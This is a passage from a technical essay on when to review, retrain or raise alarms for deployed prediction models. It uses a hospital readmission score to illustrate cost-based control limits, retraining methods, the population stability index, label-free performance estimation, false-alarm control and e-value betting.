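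Over- and underprediction can therefore need different limits. Suppose the system gives 400 of the month's patients a risk of 8% and the other 100 a risk of 18%, so it still predicts 50 readmissions. If every true risk is 4 points lower than stated, 30 patients return. The true risks are 4% and 14%, so the nurses still called the right people and the error causes no loss. If every true risk is 4 points higher, 70 patients return. The nurses should also have called the 400 patients, whose true risk is 12%, and the hospital loses the equivalent of about 9 useful calls a month.

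A band of equal width on both sides would give these two errors equal weight. This hospital should set its upper limit much closer to 50 than its lower limit. If most patients had stated risks just above 10%, it should set the lower limit much closer instead.

With 70 readmissions, the hospital would even have done better to ignore the system and call all 500 patients. That is worth about 22 useful calls, compared with 13 for following the system. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* describes this as one of two ways miscalibration can make a model worse than useless. Underestimating risk can make it worse than treating everyone when the threshold is below the event rate, and overestimating risk can make it worse than treating nobody, especially when the threshold is above the event rate.

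### A break-even calculation

Suppose an early review of the readmission system costs $20,000. Each percentage point of error costs $4,000 a month, and six months remain until the next scheduled review. The hospital thinks there is an even chance that the discrepancy is real and that a review would fix it. If the error is $d$ points, an early review pays when

$$0.5 \times 4{,}000 \times 6 \times d > 20{,}000$$

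The break-even error is about 1.7 points, or 8 readmissions a month.

Shewhart's limits for the same system allow 20 readmissions either side of 50, so an error can cost more than a review and still be far too small for the monthly chart to detect. At three standard deviations, the hospital would need about six months of data to distinguish an average excess of 8 readmissions a month from noise. Waiting for that evidence would in effect rule out an early review, because the scheduled one would be due by then.

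But it shouldn't hold a review after every month with 58 or more readmissions. A sound system has a 13% chance of such a count in any month, so this rule would cause a needless review about every eight months and cost some $32,000 a year. The break-even figure applies to a lasting error, and one month's count is weak evidence of one. The even chance assumed in the calculation should also change as data arrive.

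The hospital can update the probability that the error is real by comparing two possible true risks, 10% and 11.7%. A count of 58 readmissions is about twice as likely under the higher risk, so it doubles the odds that the error is real, while a count of 50 halves them. The table starts from even odds and assumes that every month brings 58 readmissions and that a review would fix a real error.

| Months of data | Chance that the error is real | Months until the scheduled review | Expected saving from reviewing now |
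|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6 | $20,000 |
| 1 | 67% | 5 | $22,000 |
| 2 | 80% | 4 | $21,000 |
| 3 | 89% | 3 | $18,000 |
| 4 | 94% | 2 | $13,000 |

A review is expected to be worth its cost if the hospital starts it after one or two months. After three, the hospital is much more certain of the error but has too little time left to benefit enough from fixing it. If the first month had brought 50 readmissions instead, the chance of an error would have fallen to one third and the expected saving to $11,000, and the hospital would have done better to wait.

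The starting probability matters a great deal. If the system had no history of trouble, the hospital might start at one in ten, and the same run of 58s would never raise the expected saving above $10,000. Past reviews are the best guide to the starting probability. A hospital that found a fixable fault in two of ten reviews has little reason to start at one half.

Katz (2026), in *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, gives the general form of the rule. If $p$ is the probability that the model is stale, the operator should act when

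$$p > \frac{c_{\text{churn}}}{c_{\text{churn}} + c_{\text{wait}}}$$

where $c_{\text{churn}}$ is the loss from acting needlessly and $c_{\text{wait}}$ is the extra loss from waiting when the model is stale. In the hospital's case, six months of a 1.7-point error cost $40,000, which is $20,000 more than a review. Both losses are then $20,000, and the threshold is one half. Katz notes that such a rule looks only one step ahead. A complete version would also count the value of waiting for more data, which can shift the threshold.

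The figure of $4,000 a point is probably the weakest number in the example, because it is accurate only if harm grows in proportion to the error. At the same price per patient, the harmless 0.1-point error in a system covering a million discharges would cost $800,000 a month. The hospital would do better to calculate the price from the number of patients an error moves across the threshold.

### When to retrain a model

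Retraining complicates the calculation, because retraining now affects when the next retraining will be worthwhile. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, divide time into periods. In each period the operator either retrains the model or keeps the current one. The total cost over $T$ periods is

$$C = cR + eN\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_{r(t),\,t}$$

where $c$ is the cost of retraining, $R$ is the number of retrainings, $N$ is the number of predictions per period and $e$ is the cost of a wrong one. The last term is the error rate in period $t$ of the model in use, which the operator last trained in period $r(t)$. The best schedule depends on the ratio $\alpha = c/(eN)$. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, retraining costs as much as getting 90% of one period's predictions wrong. With eight periods to go, a single retraining would have to cut the error rate by an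 average of more than 11 points to pay for itself.

The operator can't know these error rates in advance, because they include errors that models not yet trained will make on data that hasn't arrived. Regol and colleagues' method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), estimates them from the error rates of a few earlier models in later periods. A linear regression predicts a model's error rate from when it was trained, when it is in use, how old it is by then and how much the average inputs have recently changed. UPF then simulates the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, allowing for uncertainty in the forecasts, and picks the option whose cost has the lower 95th percentile. It updates the regression as new results come in.

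*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) presents an earlier method, CARA. Its example is an estate agency whose model predicts house prices. If the prices of studio flats change but customers ask only about mansions, retraining would waste money. CARA therefore gives more weight to the model's errors on recent cases that resemble the ones users are asking about. It then subtracts the same measure for the model's training data. The difference estimates the cost of the model's age. One version of CARA retrains when this cost passes a threshold, another when the accumulated cost does, and a third at fixed intervals. All three choose their settings by minimising total cost on past data.

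Regol and colleagues compared UPF with CARA and with drift detectors, which retrain whenever a statistical test finds a change, regardless of the cost of retraining. Five of the seven datasets were real: electricity prices in New South Wales, flight delays, Yelp reviews that may be fake, reviews of computer games, and wildlife photographs. The other two were synthetic. Each run had seven periods of history and eight of decisions. The table shows the percentage by which each method's cost, averaged over a range of retraining costs, exceeded the cost for an operator who knew all the error rates in advance.

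| Dataset | UPF | CARA, threshold version | Fixed schedule tuned by CARA | Best drift detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 6.5% | 12.3% | 19.7% | 16.0% |
| Flight delays | 2.5% | 2.0% | 7.9% | 18.2% |
| Yelp reviews | 1.4% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Game reviews | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Wildlife photographs | 22.1% | 58.2% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| Synthetic, inputs change | 2.8% | 3.1% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
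| Synthetic, correct answers change | 6.5% | 15.8% | 27.6% | 20.1% |

UPF beat the fixed schedule on all seven datasets and lost only to CARA's threshold version on flight delays. On the two review datasets, every method in the table came within 4% of the best possible cost, so the choice of method hardly mattered. The last column overstates the drift detectors' performance because it shows the best of six settings for each dataset, and an operator wouldn't know in advance which one to use.

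On the electricity data, UPF gained its advantage by adjusting how often it retrained to the cost of retraining. It retrained 2.5 times on average when that cost was low ($\alpha = 0.1$) and almost never when it was high ($\alpha = 0.9$), while the drift detectors behaved identically at both settings. But even UPF retrained too little at $\alpha = 0.1$. With perfect foresight, it would have retrained 5.6 times.

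Mahadevan and Mathioudakis report an even larger gap for the same kind of data. The drift detector ADWIN retrained 20 times on electricity prices, when the best schedule needed only two or three. Its average cost was 286% above the minimum, compared with 17% for never retraining. However, they measured cost with CARA's own staleness estimate, which favours CARA, and the models that ADWIN retrained were somewhat more accurate.

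Fixed schedules look better in *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026). In simulations with a model that didn't change between retrainings, a fixed schedule reached 70% accuracy after an abrupt change, while an error threshold and ADWIN reached about 61%. The threshold wasted most of its retrainings on noise before the change, and ADWIN left many of its retrainings unused. But Dasari gave each method a fixed budget of retrainings and scored only accuracy, so saving retrainings didn't improve a method's score. When Katz charged for each retraining in simulations, a threshold on estimated staleness beat a tuned calendar in all 72 settings with a change, at about two thirds of the cost. Its advantage over a tuned CUSUM was only 2.5%, and two versions that forecast the loss from waiting did worse than the CUSUM.

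How much caution is worthwhile also depends on the cost of retraining. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) tested a cautious policy on 13 data streams. It could retrain, alert a person or return to the previous model, with a separate cost for each. When the cost of retraining was low, policies with frequent retraining did best. At higher costs, the cautious policy beat never retraining, periodic retraining and retraining at every drift alarm, but only on four streams, and on each only within a limited range of costs.

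### When nobody knows the costs

Many operators would say they can't put figures on the costs of error and of intervention. Factories seem to have had the same problem, since *An economic comparison of inspection and control charting using simulation* (1997) reports that none of the analytical approaches to the economic design of control charts had found wide use in practice.

Rough cost estimates are often good enough for choosing a control limit. In the hospital's version of Duncan's model, quadrupling the cost of an undetected error to $48,000 a month would move the best limit only from 65 to about 63. A hospital that stayed at 65 would pay about 9% more than necessary. Mortarino cites a 1976 study by Chiu in which the inputs that most needed careful estimation were the size of the shift and the normal mean and spread of the process. A hospital should therefore take more care in choosing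 which rise in risk to detect than in estimating the exact cost of a review.

Simpson and Keats (1994), in *Trade-Off Analysis vs. Constrained Optimization with an Economic Control Chart Model*, use this flatness to answer the statistician Woodall's 1986 objection that economically designed charts may allow too many false alarms and miss small shifts. They reply that the engineer should start from the cheapest design and then consider similar ones. In one of their CUSUM examples, spending 1.3% more raised the average run between false alarms from 394 checks to 736 and cut the average detection delay from 7.0 checks to 4.7. The exact figures are doubtful because they rest on a cost formula that *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts* (2017) considers wrong for charts with memory, such as the CUSUM. That objection doesn't apply to the hospital's monthly limit, which has no memory, and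 the hospital's table has a similar flat stretch around 65.

Retraining rules can also work well when a cost estimate is wrong. Regol and colleagues gave UPF and CARA incorrect values of $\alpha$, and only large errors raised the total cost by more than 1%. But they ran this test on the game reviews, where no method in the table was far from the best possible cost, so the test was easy to pass.

The break-even calculation is more sensitive to the estimated price of error. If a point of error costs $2,000 a month instead of $4,000, the break-even error doubles from 1.7 points to 3.3. The hospital can repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest prices it finds plausible. If both lead to the same decision about whether to review, the exact price doesn't matter. If they don't, it may be worth paying for a better estimate before paying for a review.

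### Harm to other people and rare disasters

A more serious problem is that the operator pays for the review while other people bear much of the harm. Suppose each point of error costs $4,000 a month, of which the hospital loses only $1,000 and patients bear the rest. If the hospital counts only its own losses, the break-even error rises from 1.7 points to 6.7, or 33 readmissions a month. The hospital would then ignore errors below 6.7 points, and patients would bear three-quarters of their cost.

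Standard measures can leave out such harm too. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a system that predicts deaths in neurological intensive care. It had a positive net benefit, yet in an outside test, nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high-risk survived. The net benefit calculation didn't include the specific harm of wrongly predicting a death, which could make doctors give up on a patient too early. The paper warns against using the high-risk threshold to limit treatment.

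The calculation should include everyone's losses, but an operator has little incentive to do that unprompted. Someone who represents the people affected should help decide how much each loss counts, or a regulator can charge the operator for the harm. The Basel capital surcharge works roughly this way, since it makes a bank pay for errors that might otherwise cost its depositors or taxpayers.

Rare disasters are the hardest case for this approach. Suppose each month of uncorrected error carries a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 million. The expected cost is $10,000 a month, more than the $6,700 that a 1.7-point error ordinarily costs. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected cost is only $1,000 a month. The hospital can't determine which chance is right from its own records, because even at the higher rate there is a 96% chance of three years without a disaster. UPF's use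 of the 95th percentile doesn't help, because it guards against bad forecasts of the error rate, and UPF's formula assigns the same cost to every error.

Engineers have dealt with this kind of problem by adding limits that apply regardless of how much money relaxing them would save. A model McWilliams proposed in 1992, for example, caps how long a process may run off target in all but the worst 5% of cases. Simpson and Keats object to setting such limits before calculating how much they add to the cost. In one of their examples, requiring detection within an average of 8 checks added very little to the minimum cost, but requiring it within 4 added about 30%. The extra 30% may be justified if a late alarm could kill someone, and the calculation lets the hospital know the cost before deciding. The hospital's policy already includes one such limit, since it withdraws the score at 100 readmissions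 in a month regardless of cost.

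## Acting before outcomes arrive, on input drift or on a schedule

All the bands described so far compare predictions with outcomes, so they can reveal a fault only after the outcomes arrive. If the hospital's readmission system goes wrong on 1 June, the first complete monthly count that includes the fault comes at the end of July.

Lenders wait much longer to learn whether a model's predictions were right. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average default risk of 5%. If the model is right, about five will default, but the lender has to wait 12 months to find out, and meanwhile it keeps using the model on new applicants. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that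 fraud may come to light only after an investigation, a customer's complaint or a chargeback, in which a bank reverses a disputed payment. In medicine, when an AI system misses a cancer on a scan, the error may go unnoticed until a later examination finds the cancer.

Before outcomes arrive, engineers often act on the input data and the predictions, which they can see immediately. Others update the model regularly without waiting for signs of trouble. The argument for both is that a lender may gain more from an unreliable warning this month than from a reliable one after a year of bad loans.

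### The population stability index

Banks usually measure input drift, a change in the data fed to the system, with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the customers in the model's development data into groups, by income for instance, and then sorts current customers into the same groups. If $r_j$ is the original share of customers in group $j$ and $c_j$ is the current share, then for $B$ groups

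$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{B} (c_j - r_j)\ln\frac{c_j}{r_j}$$

The index is zero when the shares match and grows as they move apart. Suppose 30% of the hospital's patients were over 75 when developers built the readmission system, and 50% are now. The index is

$$0.2 \times \ln\frac{0.5}{0.3} - 0.2 \times \ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.17$$

By custom, a value below 0.1 requires no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher may mean rebuilding the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name and the cut-offs to a 1994 work by Lewis, who gave them in an example and didn't link them to any false alarm rate. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of metrics for medical AI, instead puts the upper cut-off at 0.2.

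The cut-offs take no account of sample size. When two samples come from the same population, their shares still differ by chance. For small differences, $\ln(c_j/r_j)$ is close to $(c_j - r_j)/r_j$, so each term of the index is roughly a squared difference divided by a share. With samples of $n$ and $m$ cases, these terms add up on average to

$$E[\text{PSI}] \approx (B-1)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

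With ten groups, the expected index is about 0.04 for two samples of 500 and 0.12 for two samples of 150. A small clinic would therefore investigate more often than not even if its patients hadn't changed.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often the index reaches 0.25, the level for rebuilding the model. They treated the original shares as exactly known, which removes half the noise when the samples are equal in size. These are their results for ten groups of equal size:

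| Current cases | Index reaches 0.25, no real change | Index reaches 0.25, true index of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

They count the low figures at the bottom right as missed changes. That seems harsh, since a true index of 0.1 is well below 0.25, so even a perfect measurement would never trigger a rebuild. The top row is the bigger problem, because a lender with 50 borrowers could rebuild a sound model because of chance variation alone.

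An ordinary significance test has the opposite weakness and can flag a trivial change when the sample is large. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and a standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change. The PSI for that change is about 0.0001, which is a better guide to whether it matters.

Potgieter and colleagues propose that the institution first decide how far any group's share may move, such as 5 percentage points, and then calculate a limit that depends on the number of cases and groups. This resembles choosing the shift before designing a CUSUM. Setting this tolerance also bounds how much a tolerated shift can change the average risk, if the risk within each group stays the same. For example, if over-75s return 17% of the time and younger patients 7%, a 5-point change in the mix alters the average risk by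 only half a percentage point.

With these rates, an increase in the share of patients over 75 from 30% to 50% would raise the average risk from 10% to 12%, the smallest rise that the hospital wants to catch quickly. A system that kept predicting 10% for everyone would then be too low on average, but the PSI of 0.17 is only high enough to prompt an investigation. The PSI would also be 0.17 if the share of patients with a new style of record number rose from 30% to 50%, even though that change would have no effect on readmissions.

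### Watching the predictions

Watching a model's predictions should filter out some irrelevant drift, because an input with little effect on the predictions can drift without changing them much. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industry and e-commerce. In six of the seven, teams mainly tracked summary measures of the predictions.

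One team knew that about 5% of its cases should be positive, and would treat a jump to 20% as a sign that something was wrong with the population or the model. A fault that leaves an input empty can cause such a jump, and the team can notice it the same day. Smaller changes are harder to distinguish from chance, especially in small batches. If a team accepts 4% to 6% positives and checks 500 cases at a time, about one batch in four will fall outside the band even when the true rate stays at 5%. With 10,000 cases per batch, that would almost never happen.

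The average prediction can also stay the same while the inputs change. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two changes among loan applicants that cancel out, one raising predicted risk and the other lowering it. They warn that an analyst who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the population was stable. But if the model is still right about each kind of applicant, the lender's overall risk hasn't changed, and there may be nothing to fix.

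The more serious gap is that predictions depend only on inputs, so monitoring inputs and predictions can miss a change in outcomes. Suppose the town cuts its home-care service and every patient's risk of readmission rises by 3 percentage points. The patients look the same on admission, so the system still predicts 50 readmissions, but 65 patients come back.

### Estimating performance without outcomes

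Some methods estimate the model's current performance from old cases with known outcomes and new cases whose outcomes are not yet known. Each depends on an assumption about what has stayed the same between the old cases and the new ones.

The simplest method uses the model's confidence to estimate its accuracy before outcomes arrive. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) sorts old cases into bins by confidence, records the share the model got right in each bin, and applies those shares to new cases. Suppose a model was right in 95% of the cases where it was confident and 70% of those where it was doubtful. If it was confident in 80% of old cases, its accuracy was 90%. If it is confident in only half of the new cases, the estimate falls to 82.5%. This works as long as the model is still right equally often at each level of confidence. A tolerance band on calibration is meant to test that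 assumption, so the estimate can't replace the band.

Importance weighting gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. When the share of over-75s rises from 30% to 50%, each old case over 75 gets a weight of 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and each younger one gets 0.71. The weighted readmission rate is 12%, so the hospital can estimate that there will be about 60 readmissions, even before any of the new patients has come back. The method assumes that patients with the same inputs still have the same risk, which statisticians call covariate shift. That assumption fails after the cut in home care, when the method would still give an estimate of 50.

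Other methods assume label shift, meaning that the outcome becomes more or less common, but readmitted patients have the same mix of characteristics as before, and so do patients who aren't readmitted. This assumption can produce a very different estimate from the same data. If the share of over-75s rises only from 30% to 35%, the estimated readmission rate is 10.5% under covariate shift but 31% under label shift. The label shift estimate is so high because about half of readmitted patients are over 75, so only a large increase in readmissions could have changed the mix that much.

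The hospital would dismiss 31% as implausible, but only because of its background knowledge about hospitals. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that any method that reliably estimates error under one of these assumptions will be wrong under the other, because the same inputs are compatible with both. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows outcomes and inputs to shift together, but assumes that only a few inputs shift.

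Another option is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors, and to raise an alarm when too many of the predicted errors are large. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) takes this approach. Because the second model learned from the same past data as the first, the alarm may also become unreliable when conditions change, and the paper acknowledges that this is hard to check without outcomes.

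### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

The main objection to acting on input drift is that drift doesn't always make predictions worse, and predictions can get worse without it. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that analysts can detect a change in inputs without outcomes, but need outcomes to identify a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Few studies have measured both input drift and prediction quality, so there is little evidence of how often one changes without the other.

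Leest and colleagues (2026) did so with a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music-streaming subscription. In one test, they lowered recorded listening activity by drawing more customers who really did listen less. In another, they imitated a failed database join by setting recorded activity to zero for a random half of customers, whose real habits hadn't changed. A third test combined the two. They compared estimates of the model's F1 score with the true score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cancellations the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Optimal transport, the method in the last column, matches new cases to old ones and assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes haven't.

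| Change in the data | Error if analysts assume no change in F1 | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption held, but did worse than assuming no change when it didn't. When both changes occurred together, assuming no change worked better than either method.

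The first column of errors also measures how far the model's performance actually moved. Performance moved least when both changes happened together, probably because they pushed the score in opposite directions. An engineer who ranked these three cases by amount of drift could easily have got their order of importance wrong.

Lending offers an example of the second kind of change. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a new lender that checks everyone's credit records for a marketing campaign, which adds a credit enquiry to every potential customer's record. A model that treats frequent enquiries as a sign of risk will then predict higher risk for people who are as reliable as before. The right response is to correct the input, whereas a real change in customers may call for retraining.

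Earlier examples also suggest that input drift is an unreliable guide to a model's accuracy. When Prathapan and colleagues put mammograms through a noise filter in 2024, the model became better at recognising healthy patients, although the test didn't show whether its detection of cancers changed. EuroSCORE became less accurate even for patients with the same recorded risk factors, because surgery improved and those patients became less likely to die.

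These cases prove that drift and harm don't always occur together, but they don't show how often a drift alarm in a working system is useful. Leest and colleagues cite earlier work on production systems when they call the correlation between drift and lost performance weak, and the faults in their own study were simulated. A count of drift alarms across many deployed systems, with the outcomes that followed, would be much better evidence.

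Input monitoring is most convincing when an input is plainly wrong. A model trained on chest X-rays will give an answer for a knee image, and that answer is clearly useless even before the patient's outcome is known. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) used control charts to find such images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. Their method separated chest X-rays from other images with 99.5% accuracy. In a simulation with 100 images a day, it detected a rise in the share of wrong inputs from at most 1% to between 3% and 5% within two days. Simple statistics such as average brightness weren't enough, so they trained a neural network to extract more useful features. They tested whether the chart could detect the wrong kind of image, which is easier than detecting a chest X-ray that the model will misread.

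### What engineers do

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026), the broadest recent review of practice, covers 94 sources, 57 of them from outside the academic literature. It found that drift in inputs and in predictions was among the most frequently monitored properties. Only two sources reported monitoring changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, the kind of change that the cut in home care would cause.

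To detect problems, the sources mostly used fixed thresholds, measures of distance between old and new data, and rules such as a valid range for a patient's age. For generative AI, they often had a language model judge the outputs. Software did most of the detecting and all of the alerting. People chose most of the metrics, did much of the investigation, and often set thresholds with some help from software. Fifteen sources reported trouble with thresholds or poor alerts. Some tools offered thresholds that adapt to the data, but Naveed and colleagues list a principled way to balance sensitivity against false alarms as an open problem.

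They also found little evidence that the tools work. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 reported no formal evaluation, and only nine reported a test in live use. Many of the sources were vendors' websites, so the review covers what companies offer better than how their customers use it.

*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar and Garcia, 2024) reports on interviews with 18 engineers. One said that the alarms weren't hard to build, but that nobody knew what limits to give them. Teams often put alerts on every input and prediction, then stopped paying attention to them. An engineer who ignored most alerts estimated that 90% needed no immediate action and could remember only one critical alert in years. Experienced engineers still preferred reading the alerts to silencing them, because they had learned which patterns mattered. Newcomers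 lack that experience, and when the person who set a limit leaves, colleagues may not know why it is there.

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the 2026 review, surveyed 91 practitioners. Respondents also reported alert fatigue and difficulty setting thresholds, and many still relied on manual checks. The paper cites another survey, of 188 practitioners, in which most models in use had no monitoring. Respondents to the 2025 survey came mainly through LinkedIn and a paid recruitment site, and two thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, so large banks may well monitor their models better.

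### Updating on a schedule

If nobody knows where to set the limits, a team can avoid the problem by retraining at fixed intervals. One engineer told Shankar and Garcia that his team retrained daily so that a model would never be more than a day out of date. The team also needed only one automated job to process new data and retrain. Among the 18 engineers interviewed, intervals ranged from an hour to several months, and none described a scientific method for choosing them. Retraining took one team three to four hours, so the team started each round as soon as the previous one finished.

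*MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) argues instead for retraining only when monitoring shows a need, because engineers are scarce and expensive. The simplicity of a schedule matters more when retraining is cheap, though no method was best in all of the previous section's cost comparisons.

A schedule doesn't make outcomes arrive sooner. Even with daily retraining, the hospital's newest complete cases would be a month old, and a lender's would be a year old. Some companies avoid this delay by paying people to label new data. That works for pictures, but not for readmissions that haven't happened yet.

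Frequent retraining can also become the tampering that Deming warned about. If the hospital refits the system each month on only the latest month's data, the standard deviation of the monthly discrepancy rises by about 41%. Refitting on the past 12 months raises it by only about 4%, but after a jump in risk from 10% to 13%, the prediction would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point a month and take a year to catch up.

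The greatest danger is a bad update that nobody notices. Suppose a hospital's records stop including readmissions to a neighbouring hospital, which make up a quarter of the total. At the next scheduled retraining, the system learns a risk of 7.5% instead of 10%. Analysts test it on other cases from the same records, which also show a 7.5% readmission rate, so the new version looks perfectly calibrated. Without the update, the system would have kept predicting 50 readmissions a month while the records showed about 37 or 38. The count would have fallen below the lower limit of 37 in more than two months out of five, and someone would have looked for the cause.

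Practitioners have reported such faults. A participant in the 2025 focus groups told Leest and colleagues that a filter had excluded a quarter of the team's data for a few months before anyone noticed. An engineer told Shankar and Garcia that two variables had been swapped in a model's training code. Training accuracy was high, and a colleague found the mistake only by reading the code.

For this reason, many teams that retrain automatically don't release automatically. The engineers in Shankar and Garcia's study checked each new version's results themselves, often released it to a few users first, and in some teams kept an older model ready to replace it. Retraining on a schedule therefore moves human review from each alarm to each release. Daily updates make this review hard to sustain, because each version of the hospital's system would cover about 17 discharges and fewer than two expected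 readmissions, far too few to judge it by its outcomes.

The hospital could keep the original version running in the background and compare its predictions with each new version's on the same patients. If the average prediction dropped from 10% to 7.5% overnight, staff wouldn't know which version was right, but they could check the records that day, before any nurse used the new scores.

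## Keeping false alarms down under continuous checking

Software can compare predictions with outcomes every day with little effort, and frequent checks find faults sooner. But each check is another chance for a false alarm. The operator has to decide whether to limit how often false alarms occur or the chance that one ever occurs.

### How false alarms add up

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. If a hospital runs one every day on new data and its system stays sound, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is

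$$1 - 0.95^{365} \approx 0.99999999$$

The hospital should expect about 18 of them, and has a 51% chance of the first within two weeks.

Shewhart's three-standard-deviation limits give a false alarm in only about 0.27% of checks, but a sound model checked monthly for ten years still has a $1 - 0.9973^{120}$, or about 28%, chance of at least one false alarm. A company that checked 1,000 sound models every month would average nearly three false alarms a month. If another model went wrong one month and the chart caught it, almost three quarters of that month's alarms would be false.

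These figures assume that each check uses new data. Daily checks often reuse most of the previous day's data, as a rolling 30-day count does, and overlapping checks tend to give false alarms at the same time. This lowers the chance of at least one false alarm, but not by enough. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied a language model that grades another system's answers. A test at the 5% level on a rolling window, repeated at every new observation, gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

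The textbook remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026) found in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* that this is too strict for overlapping tests. They instead simulate data without any change and choose the cutoff that gives the desired chance of a false alarm in any window of, say, 7 or 14 days. In their simulations, this kept false alarms close to the target and caught more real changes than Bonferroni did. They also applied the method to phone location data from young people with unstable moods, allowing a 20% chance of a false alarm per week, or roughly one a month for each patient. That rate is tolerable if the response is a phone call.

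### Subgroups and measures

A hospital that checks three measures in each of ten patient groups runs 30 tests a month. If the tests were independent and each used a 5% significance level, a system that was working properly would trigger at least one false alarm in 79% of months.

The Bonferroni correction reduces this to at most 5% of months, but it makes excess readmissions harder to detect in small groups. In a group of 50 patients with a stated risk of 10%, five readmissions are expected. A single test at the 5% level raises an alarm at 10 readmissions. Dividing that level by 30 raises the threshold to 13, more than a quarter of the group.

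The hospital could avoid the problem by pooling all patients, but then it may miss a fault confined to one group. Li simulated a mild drop in quality on a single topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop, but one that pooled all topics never did, however many answers the more expensive grader checked.

### An average or a lifetime limit

Control charts usually limit false alarms through the average run length, which is the average number of checks before a false alarm. The alternative is to limit the chance that a properly working system ever triggers an alarm, for example to 5%.

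Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that no method can offer both a finite average run length and a lifetime limit below 100% on the chance of a false alarm. If a system that is working properly has a 95% chance of never raising an alarm, the average wait for one is infinite.

A chart with a long average run length can also have a high chance of an early false alarm. For example, a chart that gave its first false alarm at the first check half the time, and otherwise at check 1,999, would have an average run length of 1,000 checks. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore design their average-run-length method so that the chance of a false alarm in the first $m$ checks is at most $m$ divided by the promised average. If the promised average is 1,000 checks, the chance of a false alarm in the first 50 is at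 most 5%.

*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists a third option, a limit on the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period. This is often the practical choice. If the hospital expects to replace its readmission system after ten years, it can allow a 5% chance of a false alarm over the 120 monthly checks. Each check can then have about a 0.04% chance of a false alarm, which puts the limits at roughly 3.5 standard deviations instead of 3.

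### Betting against the model

A statistical method is "anytime-valid" if its error guarantee holds however often people check the results and whenever they decide to stop. Most such methods work like a series of bets.

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and suspects that the true readmission risk is 12% instead of the stated 10%. She bets on every patient. If the patient returns, her capital is multiplied by $0.12/0.10 = 1.2$. If not, it is multiplied by $0.88/0.90 \approx 0.978$. If the stated 10% is right, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

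$$0.1 \times 1.2 + 0.9 \times 0.978 = 1$$

For a stated probability $p_i$ and a suspected probability $q_i$, the multiplier is

$$E_i = \begin{cases} q_i/p_i & \text{if the event happens} \\ (1-q_i)/(1-p_i) & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

Such a multiplier is an e-value, and the gambler's capital after $t$ cases is the product $M_t = E_1 E_2 \cdots E_t$. Large capital is evidence against the stated probabilities, because if they were correct, the bets would be fair and the gambler's expected capital would not grow.

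The alarm sounds when the capital reaches $1/\alpha$, which is $20 for a 5% lifetime limit. The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939:

$$P\left(M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \alpha$$

If the gambler stops as soon as she has $20, her average final capital is at least $20 times $P$, where $P$ is her probability of ever getting there. Fair bets can't raise that average above the $1 she started with, so $P$ is at most 5%.

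Here is her capital over the same five months of readmissions that illustrated the CUSUM:

| Month | Readmissions | Multiplier for the month | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 1.90 | $1.90 |
| 2 | 63 | 5.29 | $10.05 |
| 3 | 52 | 0.56 | $5.59 |
| 4 | 66 | 9.78 | $54.60 |
| 5 | 61 | 3.51 | $191.70 |

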